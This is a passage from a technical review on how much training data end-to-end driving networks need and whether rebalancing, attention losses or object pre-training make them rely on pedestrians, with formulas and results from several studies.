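Rarity alone doesn't explain why lane changes improved the least. They are the rarest action, but turns are almost as rare and improved nearly as much as lane keeping. The experiment also can't show how many lane-change samples are needed, because the number of samples grew for all three actions together.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed the amount of one type of scenario while keeping the total amount of data constant. Their path planner combines lidar with camera images processed by a convolutional network. They sorted its recorded training demonstrations, which averaged about 27 seconds, into 23 types of scenario. They then increased the share of two types on which the planner did badly, in a dataset of 2 million demonstrations. They measured error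 as the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Scenario | Demonstrations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "DOWN_SUBROAD_LC" | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road or highway from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

In the second scenario, 1,926 extra demonstrations, about 0.1% of the dataset, reduced the error by about a quarter. Zheng and colleagues found an exponent of 0.188 across the whole dataset, which means that halving the error takes 40 times as much data. If the second scenario followed that curve, the same reduction would take about 7 million extra demonstrations of ordinary driving. Part of the improvement may be due to chance, because the researchers picked scenarios with poor results, which tend to improve somewhat on retraining. Still, this is the best evidence that a few thousand well-chosen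 examples can improve an end-to-end driving model.

A network may even manage without any examples of a particular situation. Zheng and colleagues trained a planner without two types of scenario, one of which was steering around an obstacle at high speed. With 50,000 demonstrations of other driving, the planner did worse on these types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap nearly closed, and it did better on the high-speed obstacles than on the familiar scenarios. Zheng and colleagues think it combined what it had learned from driving at high speed and from avoiding obstacles at low speed. Similarly, a steering network might need fewer encounters with pedestrians if it had already learned to steer around other obstacles, although nobody seems to have tested this.

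Dimlioglu and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each part of their data, which they divided by city. They describe the improvement in a planner's driving score from adding $n$ clips of type $i$ as

$$\Delta U_i(n) = a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the largest possible improvement and $\tau_i$ determines how soon the benefit runs out. According to the formula, $3\tau_i$ clips deliver 95% of the improvement. The researchers estimated both values from small trial runs and always added the clip with the highest expected benefit. This matched the score of training on the full dataset with 42% fewer samples. The same method could work with clips sorted by the presence of pedestrians, but the formula assumes that each type of clip helps independently of the others. The results on unfamiliar scenarios suggest that this is only roughly true.

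These studies fit a wider change in the field. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) reports that earlier datasets emphasised scale, while recent ones emphasise valuable and rare scenarios.

### How reliance on vehicles changes with more data

The studies above measured driving error, which doesn't show what a network relies on. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance on surrounding vehicles at several dataset sizes. Its models use the recorded positions of vehicles instead of camera images, so the results may not apply to convolutional networks.

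Researchers trained a transformer to imitate human driving on up to 80,000 scenes of 9 seconds each. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity to predict where other vehicles would go. The probe's advantage over one that used only the raw input stopped growing at about 10,000 scenes. Driving performance levelled off after about 20,000. With more data, the model also represented distant, irrelevant vehicles less strongly than nearby ones.

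Jeon and colleagues then removed the other vehicles from the test scenes. The model left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. This suggests that the model partly relied on vehicles as a spurious cue. The effect was smaller in models trained on more data. Adding data can therefore reduce reliance on a common class, so rising attribution is not necessarily a sign of progress for every class.

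Even the larger models had a serious weakness. The imitation model's internal activity clearly emphasised the nearby vehicle only in the last second before a collision, which was too late to avoid it. Performance may still be poor when a learning curve has levelled off, because this shows only that more data of the same kind has stopped helping.

### The effective number of samples

Extra samples help less when they resemble earlier ones. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, describe this with a simple model for image classifiers outside driving. Suppose that a class consists of $N$ distinct prototypes, such as different appearances of a pedestrian, and that each sample shows one of them at random. If the first $n-1$ samples cover $E_{n-1}$ prototypes on average, the next sample repeats one of these with probability $E_{n-1}/N$ and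 otherwise adds a new one. This gives

$$E_n = 1 + \beta E_{n-1}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Starting from $E_1 = 1$ and applying the rule repeatedly gives the effective number of samples:

$$E_n = 1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}.$$

| Samples | $\beta = 0.99$ (100 prototypes) | $\beta = 0.999$ (1,000 prototypes) | $\beta = 0.9999$ (10,000 prototypes) |
|---|---|---|---|
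| 100 | 63 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 632 | 952 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 6,321 |

With $\beta = 0.999$, 100 samples count as about 95, while 10,000 count as only about 1,000. Covering 95% of the $N$ prototypes takes about $3N$ samples. The curve has nearly the same shape as the one Dimlioglu and colleagues fitted to driving data, with $N$ in place of $\tau_i$.

The formula could explain why equal sample counts may not be enough for different classes. If clear sky had 100 prototypes and pedestrians had 10,000, then 1,000 samples of each would cover practically all of the sky prototypes but less than a tenth of the pedestrian ones. These values of $N$ are invented, though, and the formula gives no way to measure them. Cui and colleagues had no good way to find $N$ for each class, so they used one value for a whole dataset and tuned $\beta$. They developed the formula to weight the loss,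 and it doesn't give the number of pedestrian samples a steering network needs. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) still covers it as a weighting method.

### Driving with 400, 1,600 or 6,400 labelled images

*Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta et al., 2020) tested how many labelled images a driving system needs in the CARLA simulator. The system has two networks. A perception model turns the camera image into a segmentation map, and a driving agent uses the map, the car's speed and a navigation command to control the car. The researchers trained the perception model on 400, 1,600 or 6,400 images with six classes, including pedestrians. For each size, they trained the driving agent five times with different random seeds. They tested the agents in a town and weather conditions that were absent from the training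 data.

Driving performance did not differ significantly between 1,600 and 6,400 images, and it dropped slightly with 400. The researchers estimated that people would need about 200 hours to label 400 images and 3,200 hours to label 6,400.

This result doesn't show that a network can learn to drive from 400 images, because the perception model had already trained on a large set of everyday photographs that includes people and vehicles. The driving agent also learned from about 10 hours of driving, recorded at 10 frames per second. Despite the overall result, the 6,400-image model may benefit road users, because agents using it had slightly fewer collisions in dense traffic.

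In a separate test, Behl and colleagues gave the driving agent perfect segmentation maps and varied the list of classes. Reducing the list from 14 classes to 6 slightly improved driving. When they also relabelled lane markings as road, the success rate fell from 67% to 29%. Khan and colleagues also found a large effect when they removed road lines. Every version kept pedestrians as a separate class, so the test didn't measure how much the agent depended on that class.

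### How many frames an attribution measurement needs

Once a network is trained, the number of frames needed to measure its attribution depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose an analyst wants the mean relative attribution of pedestrians, their attribution share divided by their pixel share. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from frame to frame, the mean of $n$ independent frames has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Setting this distance equal to the desired margin $E$ gives

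$$1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = E \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{E}\right)^2 .$$

With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a margin of 0.1, the result is $29.4^2$, or about 864 frames. A margin of 0.2 would require only 216. Every one of these frames must contain a pedestrian, so if 5% of frames do, the analyst needs about 17,280 frames in total to get 864.

The next table applies the same standard deviation and margin to other classes. The first three frame shares come from the InfraParis dataset, and the last comes from the earlier invented example, in which drivers steer around a pedestrian in 250 of 100,000 frames.

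| What the frame must contain | Share of frames | Total frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 99.4% | 870 |
| Person | 51.4% | 1,680 |
| Bus | 9.4% | 9,200 |
| Driver steering around a pedestrian | 0.25% | 345,600 |

Random sampling is therefore a very inefficient way to study the encounters that matter most. Searching the recordings for them or creating them in a simulator is better.

The standard deviation of 1.5 is only an example, and an analyst should estimate the real value from a pilot of perhaps 100 frames. It may be much larger for small classes, whose relative attribution can vary more. A standard deviation of 5 would raise the requirement from 864 frames to 9,604. If a few frames have extreme scores, the formula may be inaccurate even with that many frames.

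Comparing two networks takes fewer frames if both process the same ones. Suppose the two networks' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 and have a correlation of 0.8. The differences between paired scores then have a variance of $2 \times 1.5^2 \times (1-0.8) = 0.9$, and a margin of 0.1 takes about 346 frames. With separate frames, the same margin would take about 1,729 per network.

Intervention tests need a separate sample-size calculation. An analyst needs up to 384 independent pairs of images to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often adding a pedestrian changes the steering. Showing with 95% confidence that a network ignores fewer than 1% of relevant pedestrians takes about 300 encounters without a failure. Extra frames reduce only random error, so they won't correct the result if Grad-CAM puts a lane line's attribution on the sky.

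### Consecutive frames add little

The formula assumes independent frames, but neighbouring video frames are almost the same. If every pair of frames in a clip has a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ frames are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 30 frames with a correlation of 0.9, this is 30/27.1, or about 1.1. An analyst who needs 864 independent frames would therefore have to use about 780 such clips, or more than 23,000 frames. Longer clips would not help, because $m_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is also about 1.1.

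In a real recording, the correlation between frames usually falls as they get further apart. If it is 0.9 between neighbouring frames, 0.81 between frames two steps apart and so on, heatmaps from 30 consecutive frames provide only about as much information as 2.3 independent ones.

With a correlation of 0.9 between boxes of the same person, the 440,000 boxes around people in BDD100K's tracking data provide about as much information as 26,500 independent samples. The true number is probably lower, since people filmed on the same drive share a street and lighting.

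This quantity is the effective sample size, which Cui and colleagues distinguish from their effective number of samples. The effective sample size describes how precisely one can measure an average from correlated data, while the effective number estimates how much variety a training set covers. A thousand pedestrians in similar clothes might be enough to measure attribution precisely on similar people, but they would be a poor training set.

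### Why there is no universal number

Extra data stopped helping much at very different points in the driving studies. The hours for two of the studies are converted from scenes and demonstrations.

| Study | What the trained network does | Measure | Where improvement slows or stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Imitates driving from recorded positions | Driving in simulation | About 50 hours |
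| Naumann and colleagues | Plans a path from camera images | Distance between failures on simulated highways | 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Plans a path from cameras and lidar | Safety and comfort in simulation | 1,500 to 5,250 hours |
| Behl and colleagues | Labels images for a driving agent | Success rate in CARLA | 1,600 labelled images |

The estimates in hours differ by a factor of up to about 100, and none of them refers to attribution on an object class. Even within the NVIDIA study, the estimate depends on the metric and the network. Path error was still falling at 8,192 hours, although the distance between failures had stopped improving at 256. The larger ResNet-50 needed about 3,000 hours to reach the path error that ResNet-18 reached at 8,192. For lane changes, it needed 78% fewer hours.

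A figure such as "1,000 pedestrians per dataset" would mean little unless the reader also knew the network, the task, the required performance, how varied the pedestrians are and how often they affect the driving.

### Finding the number for one network

Researchers can still find the number for a particular network and task by training the network on progressively larger sets of encounters. In a simulator, they could create training sets with 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 encounters in which the driver steers around a pedestrian. Each set should include all the encounters from the smaller ones. As in the experiment outlined earlier, barriers would replace the missing pedestrians in the smaller sets to keep the number of frames and the steering angles the same. The number of pedestrians who don't affect the steering should grow in proportion, because otherwise a greater share of pedestrians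 would coincide with steering changes in the larger sets.

Researchers should train several networks at each size, with different random seeds and different random choices of encounters, because results can vary widely between runs. When Behl and colleagues trained an existing driving model on camera images with five seeds, its success rate averaged 25.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, and the best network did about twice as well as the worst. With that much variation and five networks at each size, a difference of less than about 9 points between two sizes could easily be due to chance. Researchers should also report every network's results. Jeon and colleagues trained three networks at each size but used only the best one for their probes, which hides the variation.

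All the networks should then process the same test images, taken in places that do not appear in the training data. At each size, the researchers would measure the relative attribution of pedestrians and run an intervention test on pairs of images that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present. The test result is the change in the network's steering divided by the change in a competent driver's steering, so a value of 1 is a full response. The numbers below are invented.

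| Encounters in training | Relative attribution of pedestrians | Response compared with the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 0.62 |
| 800 | 3.1 | 0.80 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 0.83 |
| 3,200 | 3.1 | 0.84 |

Before training, the researchers should state what they will count as a plateau. One possible rule is that the 95% confidence interval for the change in response must lie entirely between −0.1 and +0.1 for two doublings in a row. Requiring only that the change be statistically insignificant would be too weak, because with two or three networks per size, almost any change would qualify.

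If the response has a standard deviation of 0.04 between networks, five networks per size give an interval of about ±0.06 around each change in response. The step from 400 to 800 encounters raises the response by 0.18 and fails the rule. The next two steps raise it by 0.03 and 0.01 and pass, so the plateau starts at about 800 encounters.

Relative attribution levels off earlier, at about 400 encounters, when the network makes only 62% of the necessary steering change. Researchers who relied on the heatmaps alone would have stopped collecting data too soon. When the two measures disagree, researchers should rely on the steering response, because it measures what the car would do.

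If the response had levelled off at 0.3 instead of 0.84, more encounters of the same kind would probably not help. The pedestrians might cover too few pixels in the network's input, or the network might be too small. The researchers could test these explanations by repeating part of the experiment with a higher image resolution or a larger network.

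## Does rebalancing the data or the training correct the bias?

Collecting thousands of new encounters with pedestrians is expensive, so engineers often rebalance their existing recordings instead. They can train the network on rare examples more often, or give errors on those examples more weight. Most tests of these methods measure only accuracy or driving performance, and both can improve without any change in what the network relies on.

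### Repeating rare images and discarding common ones

Random oversampling repeats examples of a rare class, while random undersampling discards examples of a common one. If the largest class has $n_{\max}$ examples and class $c$ has $n_c$, full oversampling uses each example of class $c$ an average of

$$r_c = \frac{n_{\max}}{n_c}$$

times. Katare, Noguero and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users by Addressing Class Imbalance*, combined both methods to train perception models. In their main dataset, nuScenes, oversampling alone would have to use each cyclist 8.8 times to match the number of adult pedestrians. Undersampling alone would discard 89% of the pedestrians.

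Repeating images adds no new cyclists, so a network may memorise the ones it has. Katare and colleagues also rotated and flipped images to add variety, but a flipped cyclist is still the same person on the same bicycle. In a steering network, flipping an image also requires reversing the sign of the steering target, and the flipped image shows traffic on the wrong side of the road.

Resampling whole frames hardly changes a class's pixel share. In the InfraParis images, people appear in about half the frames. Discarding every frame without a person would only raise people's pixel share from 0.16% to about 0.31%, because the remaining frames still contain road and sky.

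### Weighting the loss

Loss weighting leaves the images alone and makes errors on rare classes more expensive. For example $i$, let $y_{ic}$ be 1 if $c$ is the true class and 0 otherwise, and let $p_{ic}$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$. The weighted loss is

$$L_i = -\sum_c w_c\, y_{ic} \log p_{ic}, \qquad w_c = \frac{1}{f_c},$$

where $f_c$ is the class's share of the labels. The Delft group's weights are 4.6 for pedestrians, 40.7 for cyclists and 41.3 for motorcyclists, before scaling. An error on a cyclist therefore costs about nine times as much as the same error on a pedestrian.

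Weighting the loss also causes more false alarms. If $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ given the image, a network that minimises the weighted loss outputs values proportional to $w_k\,p(k \mid x)$. With inverse-frequency weights, it picks the class with the highest ratio $p(k \mid x)/p(k)$, where $p(k)$ is the class's frequency. Chan and colleagues applied this rule to the output of an already trained segmentation network. In their data, people cover 0.22% of the pixels and drivable surface about 25%. If the network gives a pixel a 2% chance of being a person and a 98% chance of being drivable surface, the ratios are 9.1 and 3.9, so the rule labels the pixel "person".

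The table compares this rule with the usual one, which picks the most probable class. Recall is the fraction of a person that the network finds, and precision is the fraction of a predicted person that is correct. Both are averages over separate regions of the image. Chan and colleagues calculated the class frequencies separately for each pixel position.

| Result for people | Most probable class | Divided by frequency |
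|---|---|---|
| Recall | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| Precision | 61.1% | 37.4% |
| IoU | 31.7% | 27.5% |
| People missed entirely | 36% | 17% |
| Regions labelled "person" (true number: 368) | 289 | 857 |

The new rule halved the number of missed people, but it predicted more than twice as many person regions as there really were. The mean IoU over all classes fell from 68.8% to 63.6%.

Recall rose by 25 points even though the network was unchanged. Dividing by $p(k)$ subtracts a constant from the class score on a logarithmic scale, which does not affect the gradient, so the Grad-CAM map for "person" is identical under both rules. Better recall after rebalancing is not, on its own, evidence that a network relies on different parts of the image.

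A steering loss has no class terms to weight, but an engineer can weight whole frames:

$$L = \frac{\sum_n w_n(\hat{y}_n-y_n)^2}{\sum_n w_n}.$$

In the earlier example, pedestrians changed the correct command in 2% of frames, and ignoring them raised the average loss by 6%. If those frames get a weight of 10, ignoring pedestrians raises the weighted average loss by 51%. But the engineer has to know which frames to weight. If pedestrians are visible in half of all frames and all of those get a weight of 10, the increase is only 11%, because most of the extra weight goes to frames where pedestrians don't change the correct command.

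Frame weights can also make the car steer when it doesn't need to. Suppose the network gives the same output for ten frames that show a pedestrian. The driver steers around the pedestrian in one frame, with a target of −0.004, and drives straight in the other nine, with a target of 0. The output with the lowest squared error is −0.0004. If the frame with the swerve has a weight of 10, that output becomes −0.0021, so the car makes about half a swerve for every such pedestrian.

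### Balanced sampling of query points

An end-to-end driving model can have object classes in its loss if it learns a perception task alongside driving. *NEAT*, which predicts what is present at points on an overhead map, has five classes: road, obstacle, red light, green light and none. Most points on the map are road or empty space, so the researchers balanced the training points rather than the images.

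For each scene, the training program sorts the available points by class and tries to draw an equal number, $M/K$, from each of the $K$ classes. It starts with the rarest class and adds any shortfall to the next class's target. Suppose it must draw 60 points from five classes, or 12 per class, and the scene has no red-light points, 4 green-light points and 200 obstacle points. The 12 missing red-light points raise the green-light target to 24. Only 4 are available, so the remaining 20 raise the obstacle target to 32. The program draws 12 points each from road and empty space.

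This method doesn't repeat any images, but vehicles can still outnumber people within the "obstacle" class, which includes both. The same points also train the model's path prediction, which the researchers found benefits less from special sampling. Learning the perception task improved the driving score by 30%, but the ablation study doesn't compare balanced with random sampling, so it provides no evidence that the balancing itself improved driving or changed the model's attention.

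### The Delft group's before-and-after tests

Katare and colleagues provide the broadest test of rebalancing on driving images, but all their networks are perception models. Besides resampling, flipping and loss weighting, they propose adjusting the weights during training if a class keeps producing errors. They tested ResNet18 and a vision transformer on nuScenes, and two 3D object detectors, CenterPoint and FS3D, on the Argoverse 2 and Waymo datasets.

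Their two main metrics are IoU, the same overlap score as before, and NDS. NDS, the nuScenes Detection Score, combines detection accuracy with the quality of the detected boxes:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{m}\big(1-\min(1,m)\big)\Big].$$

Here mAP is mean average precision, which summarises precision across levels of recall and is averaged over classes. The sum covers five average errors $m$, for position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. A detector with an mAP of 0.6 and an average of 0.3 for each error would score 0.65, or 65%.

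| Network | Dataset | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | nuScenes | IoU | 71.3% | 75.6% |
| | | NDS | 80.6% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer | nuScenes | IoU | 74.9% | 79.2% |
| | | NDS | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| CenterPoint | Argoverse 2 | mAP | 37.4% | 45.2% |
| FS3D | Argoverse 2 | mAP | 49.4% | 51.9% |

The nuScenes gains are averages over the classes, so they don't show whether results improved more for cyclists than for pedestrians. They also come from several methods used together, so the effects of loss weighting and resampling can't be separated. On Waymo, the improvements were about one point or less, and were smaller for cyclists than for the other classes.

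In one test, however, Katare and colleagues found that CenterPoint's precision and recall fell after rebalancing for all four classes measured (cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists). The mAP dropped from 0.69 to 0.63 for pedestrians and from 0.47 to 0.45 for cyclists, the class that most needed improvement. The group concludes that it needs more refined methods.

The NDS figures are also somewhat doubtful. In a separate table, ResNet18 has an NDS of 72.0 in normal conditions and 31.2 in bad weather. Both numbers equal the plain average of the three class IoUs in the group's 2024 paper, so that table may use a simpler score than the NDS formula.

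Most of these results concern only accuracy. For the 3D detectors, the group also measured selectivity, which it had used in earlier work, and sensitivity, both before and after rebalancing. Sensitivity is the rate at which detection confidence changes with an input feature, much like a plain gradient map. In FS3D, selectivity for pedestrians rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and sensitivity for motorcyclists rose from 0.70 to 0.76, while the scores for cyclists hardly improved. Neither selectivity nor sensitivity measures the share of attribution that falls on a class.

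Katare and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye. With equal class counts, the transformer's attention concentrated on moving objects, but it still confused different road users, as in the group's 2024 tests. The clearest example of a measured before-and-after change in attribution is still the face-attribute study, which is not about driving.

### When the common class contains the important frames

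Weighting classes by frequency can make an end-to-end driving model worse. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) tested such weights on TransFuser++, which takes camera images and lidar data in the CARLA simulator and outputs a path and a target speed. The model chooses the target speed from eight values between 0 and 20 metres per second, so the classes are speeds rather than objects.

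The usual training method weights each speed by the inverse of its frequency. Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85 on 400 short routes, averaged over three training seeds. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

Zimmerlin and colleagues think the problem was the weight for a target speed of zero, the most common class. Many of its frames show a car waiting at a red light and are redundant. Others show the car stopping for a pedestrian or a stop sign, and are among the most important in the dataset. All of them had a weight of 0.29, while frames with a target of 16 metres per second had a weight of 4.76. An error while cruising therefore added 16 times as much to the training loss as an error while braking for a person, so the model could miss short stops with little penalty.

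Weighting steering angles by inverse frequency could have the same effect. The gentle swerve in an earlier example follows a curve with a radius of 250 metres, which takes only about 9 degrees of steering-wheel movement in a typical car. Most of Valeo's recordings fall in a range that includes this angle, so the weighting would group the swerve with the most common angles and reduce its weight, while favouring sharp turns at empty junctions.

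### Keeping the frames where the target changes

As an alternative, Zimmerlin and colleagues selected frames by whether the correct output had changed. They kept a frame if the target speed differed from the previous frame's by more than 0.1 metres per second, or if the direction to any point on the planned path differed by more than 0.5 degrees. About 40% of frames passed, and they also kept a random 14% of the rest, which left 51% of the dataset. They trained for twice as many epochs to keep the number of weight updates about the same.

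| Result on secret test routes | All frames | Filtered frames |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Route completed | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Infraction factor (1 = no infractions) | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The scores are low because the routes are long and difficult. A difference of 0.4 is too small to show that filtering improves driving, but the result suggests that about half the frames were redundant.

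The filter uses no object labels, yet it could change how informative pedestrians are. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 frames with a pedestrian, and the driver reacts in 250 of them. If the filter keeps all 250 and half of the others, the share of pedestrian frames with a reaction rises from 5% to 9.5%. Zimmerlin and colleagues measured only driving, so it is unknown whether this increases the attribution on pedestrians.

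Another experiment supports the idea that co-occurrence matters. The rule-based driver that produced the training data originally slowed for pedestrians who were still hidden behind parked vehicles. The researchers adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, when the pedestrian was clearly visible. Models trained on the new data hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the rule-based driver's own collision rate stayed the same. The models probably improved because a visible pedestrian had become a clear signal to brake.

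Recording each type of traffic scenario equally often doesn't help if the recordings all show the same thing. Much of the Tübingen dataset came from 50 routes for each scenario type, and Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) based the training set for *PlanT 2.0* on it. Their planner receives a list of objects instead of camera images, which makes intervention tests easy. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones and left the warning sign, it didn't react. They attribute these failures to the lack of variety in CARLA's obstacles, which can't be fixed by repeating the same scenes.

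### Training the attention map directly

Researchers can guide a model's attention during training instead of rebalancing the data. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, from a team at the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona, does this with the team's model, CIL++. The model processes three camera images with a convolutional network, combines the results in a transformer, and outputs steering and acceleration.

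The team used CARLA's segmentation and depth maps to make a mask for each image. The mask marks vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres, depending on the town. The training program shrinks the mask to the grid of the last convolutional layer and scales its values $M_j$ to add up to 1. It then compares them with the average attention $A_j$ that each grid cell receives in the transformer's last layer:

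$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_j M_j \log\!\left(\varepsilon + \frac{M_j}{A_j+\varepsilon}\right), \qquad L = L_{\text{act}} + 10\,L_{\text{att}},$$

where $L_{\text{act}}$ is the error in steering and acceleration and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. If a cell has half of the mask's total but only a tenth of the attention, it adds $0.5 \log 5$, or about 0.8, to the attention loss. Cells outside the mask add nothing, but attention spent on them is missing from the marked cells.

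The researchers trained the models on 14 hours of driving in one town and tested them in another town with different weather. They also tried two older methods, which need a mask both during training and while the car is driving.

| Training method | Routes completed successfully | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41% | 60 |
| Mask as an extra input channel | 42% | 59 |
| Image multiplied by the mask | 66% | 77 |
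| Attention loss | 79% | 86 |
| Attention loss with noisy masks | 71% | 80 |

The attention loss helped most when there was little training data. With 4 hours of driving data, it raised the success rate from 16% to 65%. With 55 hours from six towns, it raised the success rate only from 70% to 73%, but the driving score rose from 36 to 58 because the model committed fewer infractions. Each result is an average of three driving tests with random traffic, which doesn't capture the variation between training runs.

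The mask doesn't correct the imbalance between pedestrians and vehicles, because every marked pixel counts equally. If vehicles cover 16 times as much of the image as pedestrians, the loss trains the model to put 16 times as much attention on vehicles. A person on the pavement also counts as much per pixel as one in the road. It would be simple to give pedestrian pixels a higher value in the mask, but the Barcelona experiments did not include this change.

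### Pre-training on objects

In *CROCODILE*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues at Nagoya University (2024) tried to make driving models depend more on objects without adding to the driving loss. They added a training stage between ordinary pre-training on photographs and training on driving actions. The new stage used about 200,000 BDD100K images with boxes around the objects.

For each image, the method takes the largest object and compares three sets of features:

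- features from a crop of the object alone, which contain almost no background;
- features from the object's position in the feature map of the whole image;
- features from the same map with the box shifted by 25–50% of its width and height.

Let $S^+$ be the similarity between the first two and $S^-$ the similarity between the first and third. The loss is

$$L = 2 + S^- - S^+ .$$

Training lowers the bias by making an object's features in the full image resemble those of the isolated object and differ from those of its surroundings. The whole network was then trained to classify which driving actions were available.

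Zhang and colleagues measured the share of each network's built-in attention map that fell inside object boxes, which is the attribution share of all objects combined. This share rose with longer pre-training and was higher than the baselines' for all three convolutional networks they tested. Pre-training on ordinary object detection worked less well. Five licensed drivers rated the new heatmaps 3.44 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.48 for the standard network's.

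Driving decisions became less accurate as attribution on objects rose, which suggests that high attribution on objects should not be a goal in itself. Some of that attribution may have shifted from road markings or free space, which are useful for driving but are not objects with bounding boxes.

The method may also favour vehicles, because the largest object in a road scene is usually a nearby car. The share of attribution on objects fell when the team trained on random objects instead of the largest ones. That share covers all classes, so attribution on pedestrians could have dropped while the method increased the total.

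### Auditing a model with a map it was trained to produce

An attention loss directly rewards maps that highlight pedestrians. After training with this loss, such a map shows that the training worked as intended, but it is much weaker evidence that pedestrians affect the driving.

In CIL++, the sky can influence the steering even if its cells receive no attention in the final layer. The attention loss applies only to the last of four transformer layers, so information about the sky can mix into a pedestrian's cell in an earlier layer. A standard transformer also adds each cell's features back in after the attention calculation, and CIL++ averages all the cells with equal weight to calculate its output, so a sky cell's own features can still affect the steering.

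The Barcelona team's pedestrian example, described earlier, shows that the map can change while the behaviour stays the same, since both models braked. But the better driving scores suggest that the attention loss affected the driving as well as the map. To test whether the content of the masks caused the improvement, researchers could train a control model on masks taken from unrelated images.

The attention map can still help find faults. If it doesn't highlight a nearby pedestrian despite being trained to, something has probably gone wrong. But to show that the model responds to pedestrians, an auditor still needs an intervention test that adds or removes them. The auditor should also change regions that the map leaves dark, for example by turning a blue sky grey. If the steering changes, the model depends on something that the map doesn't show.

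An attribution method not used in training, such as integrated gradients calculated separately for steering and acceleration, could help identify which regions to test. It could do the same for the CROCODILE networks, although their training shaped the features and did not set a target for the final map. Zhang and colleagues compared attention shares, accuracy and human ratings, and the Barcelona team compared driving scores and example maps. Neither team removed pedestrians from the images to see whether the output changed.
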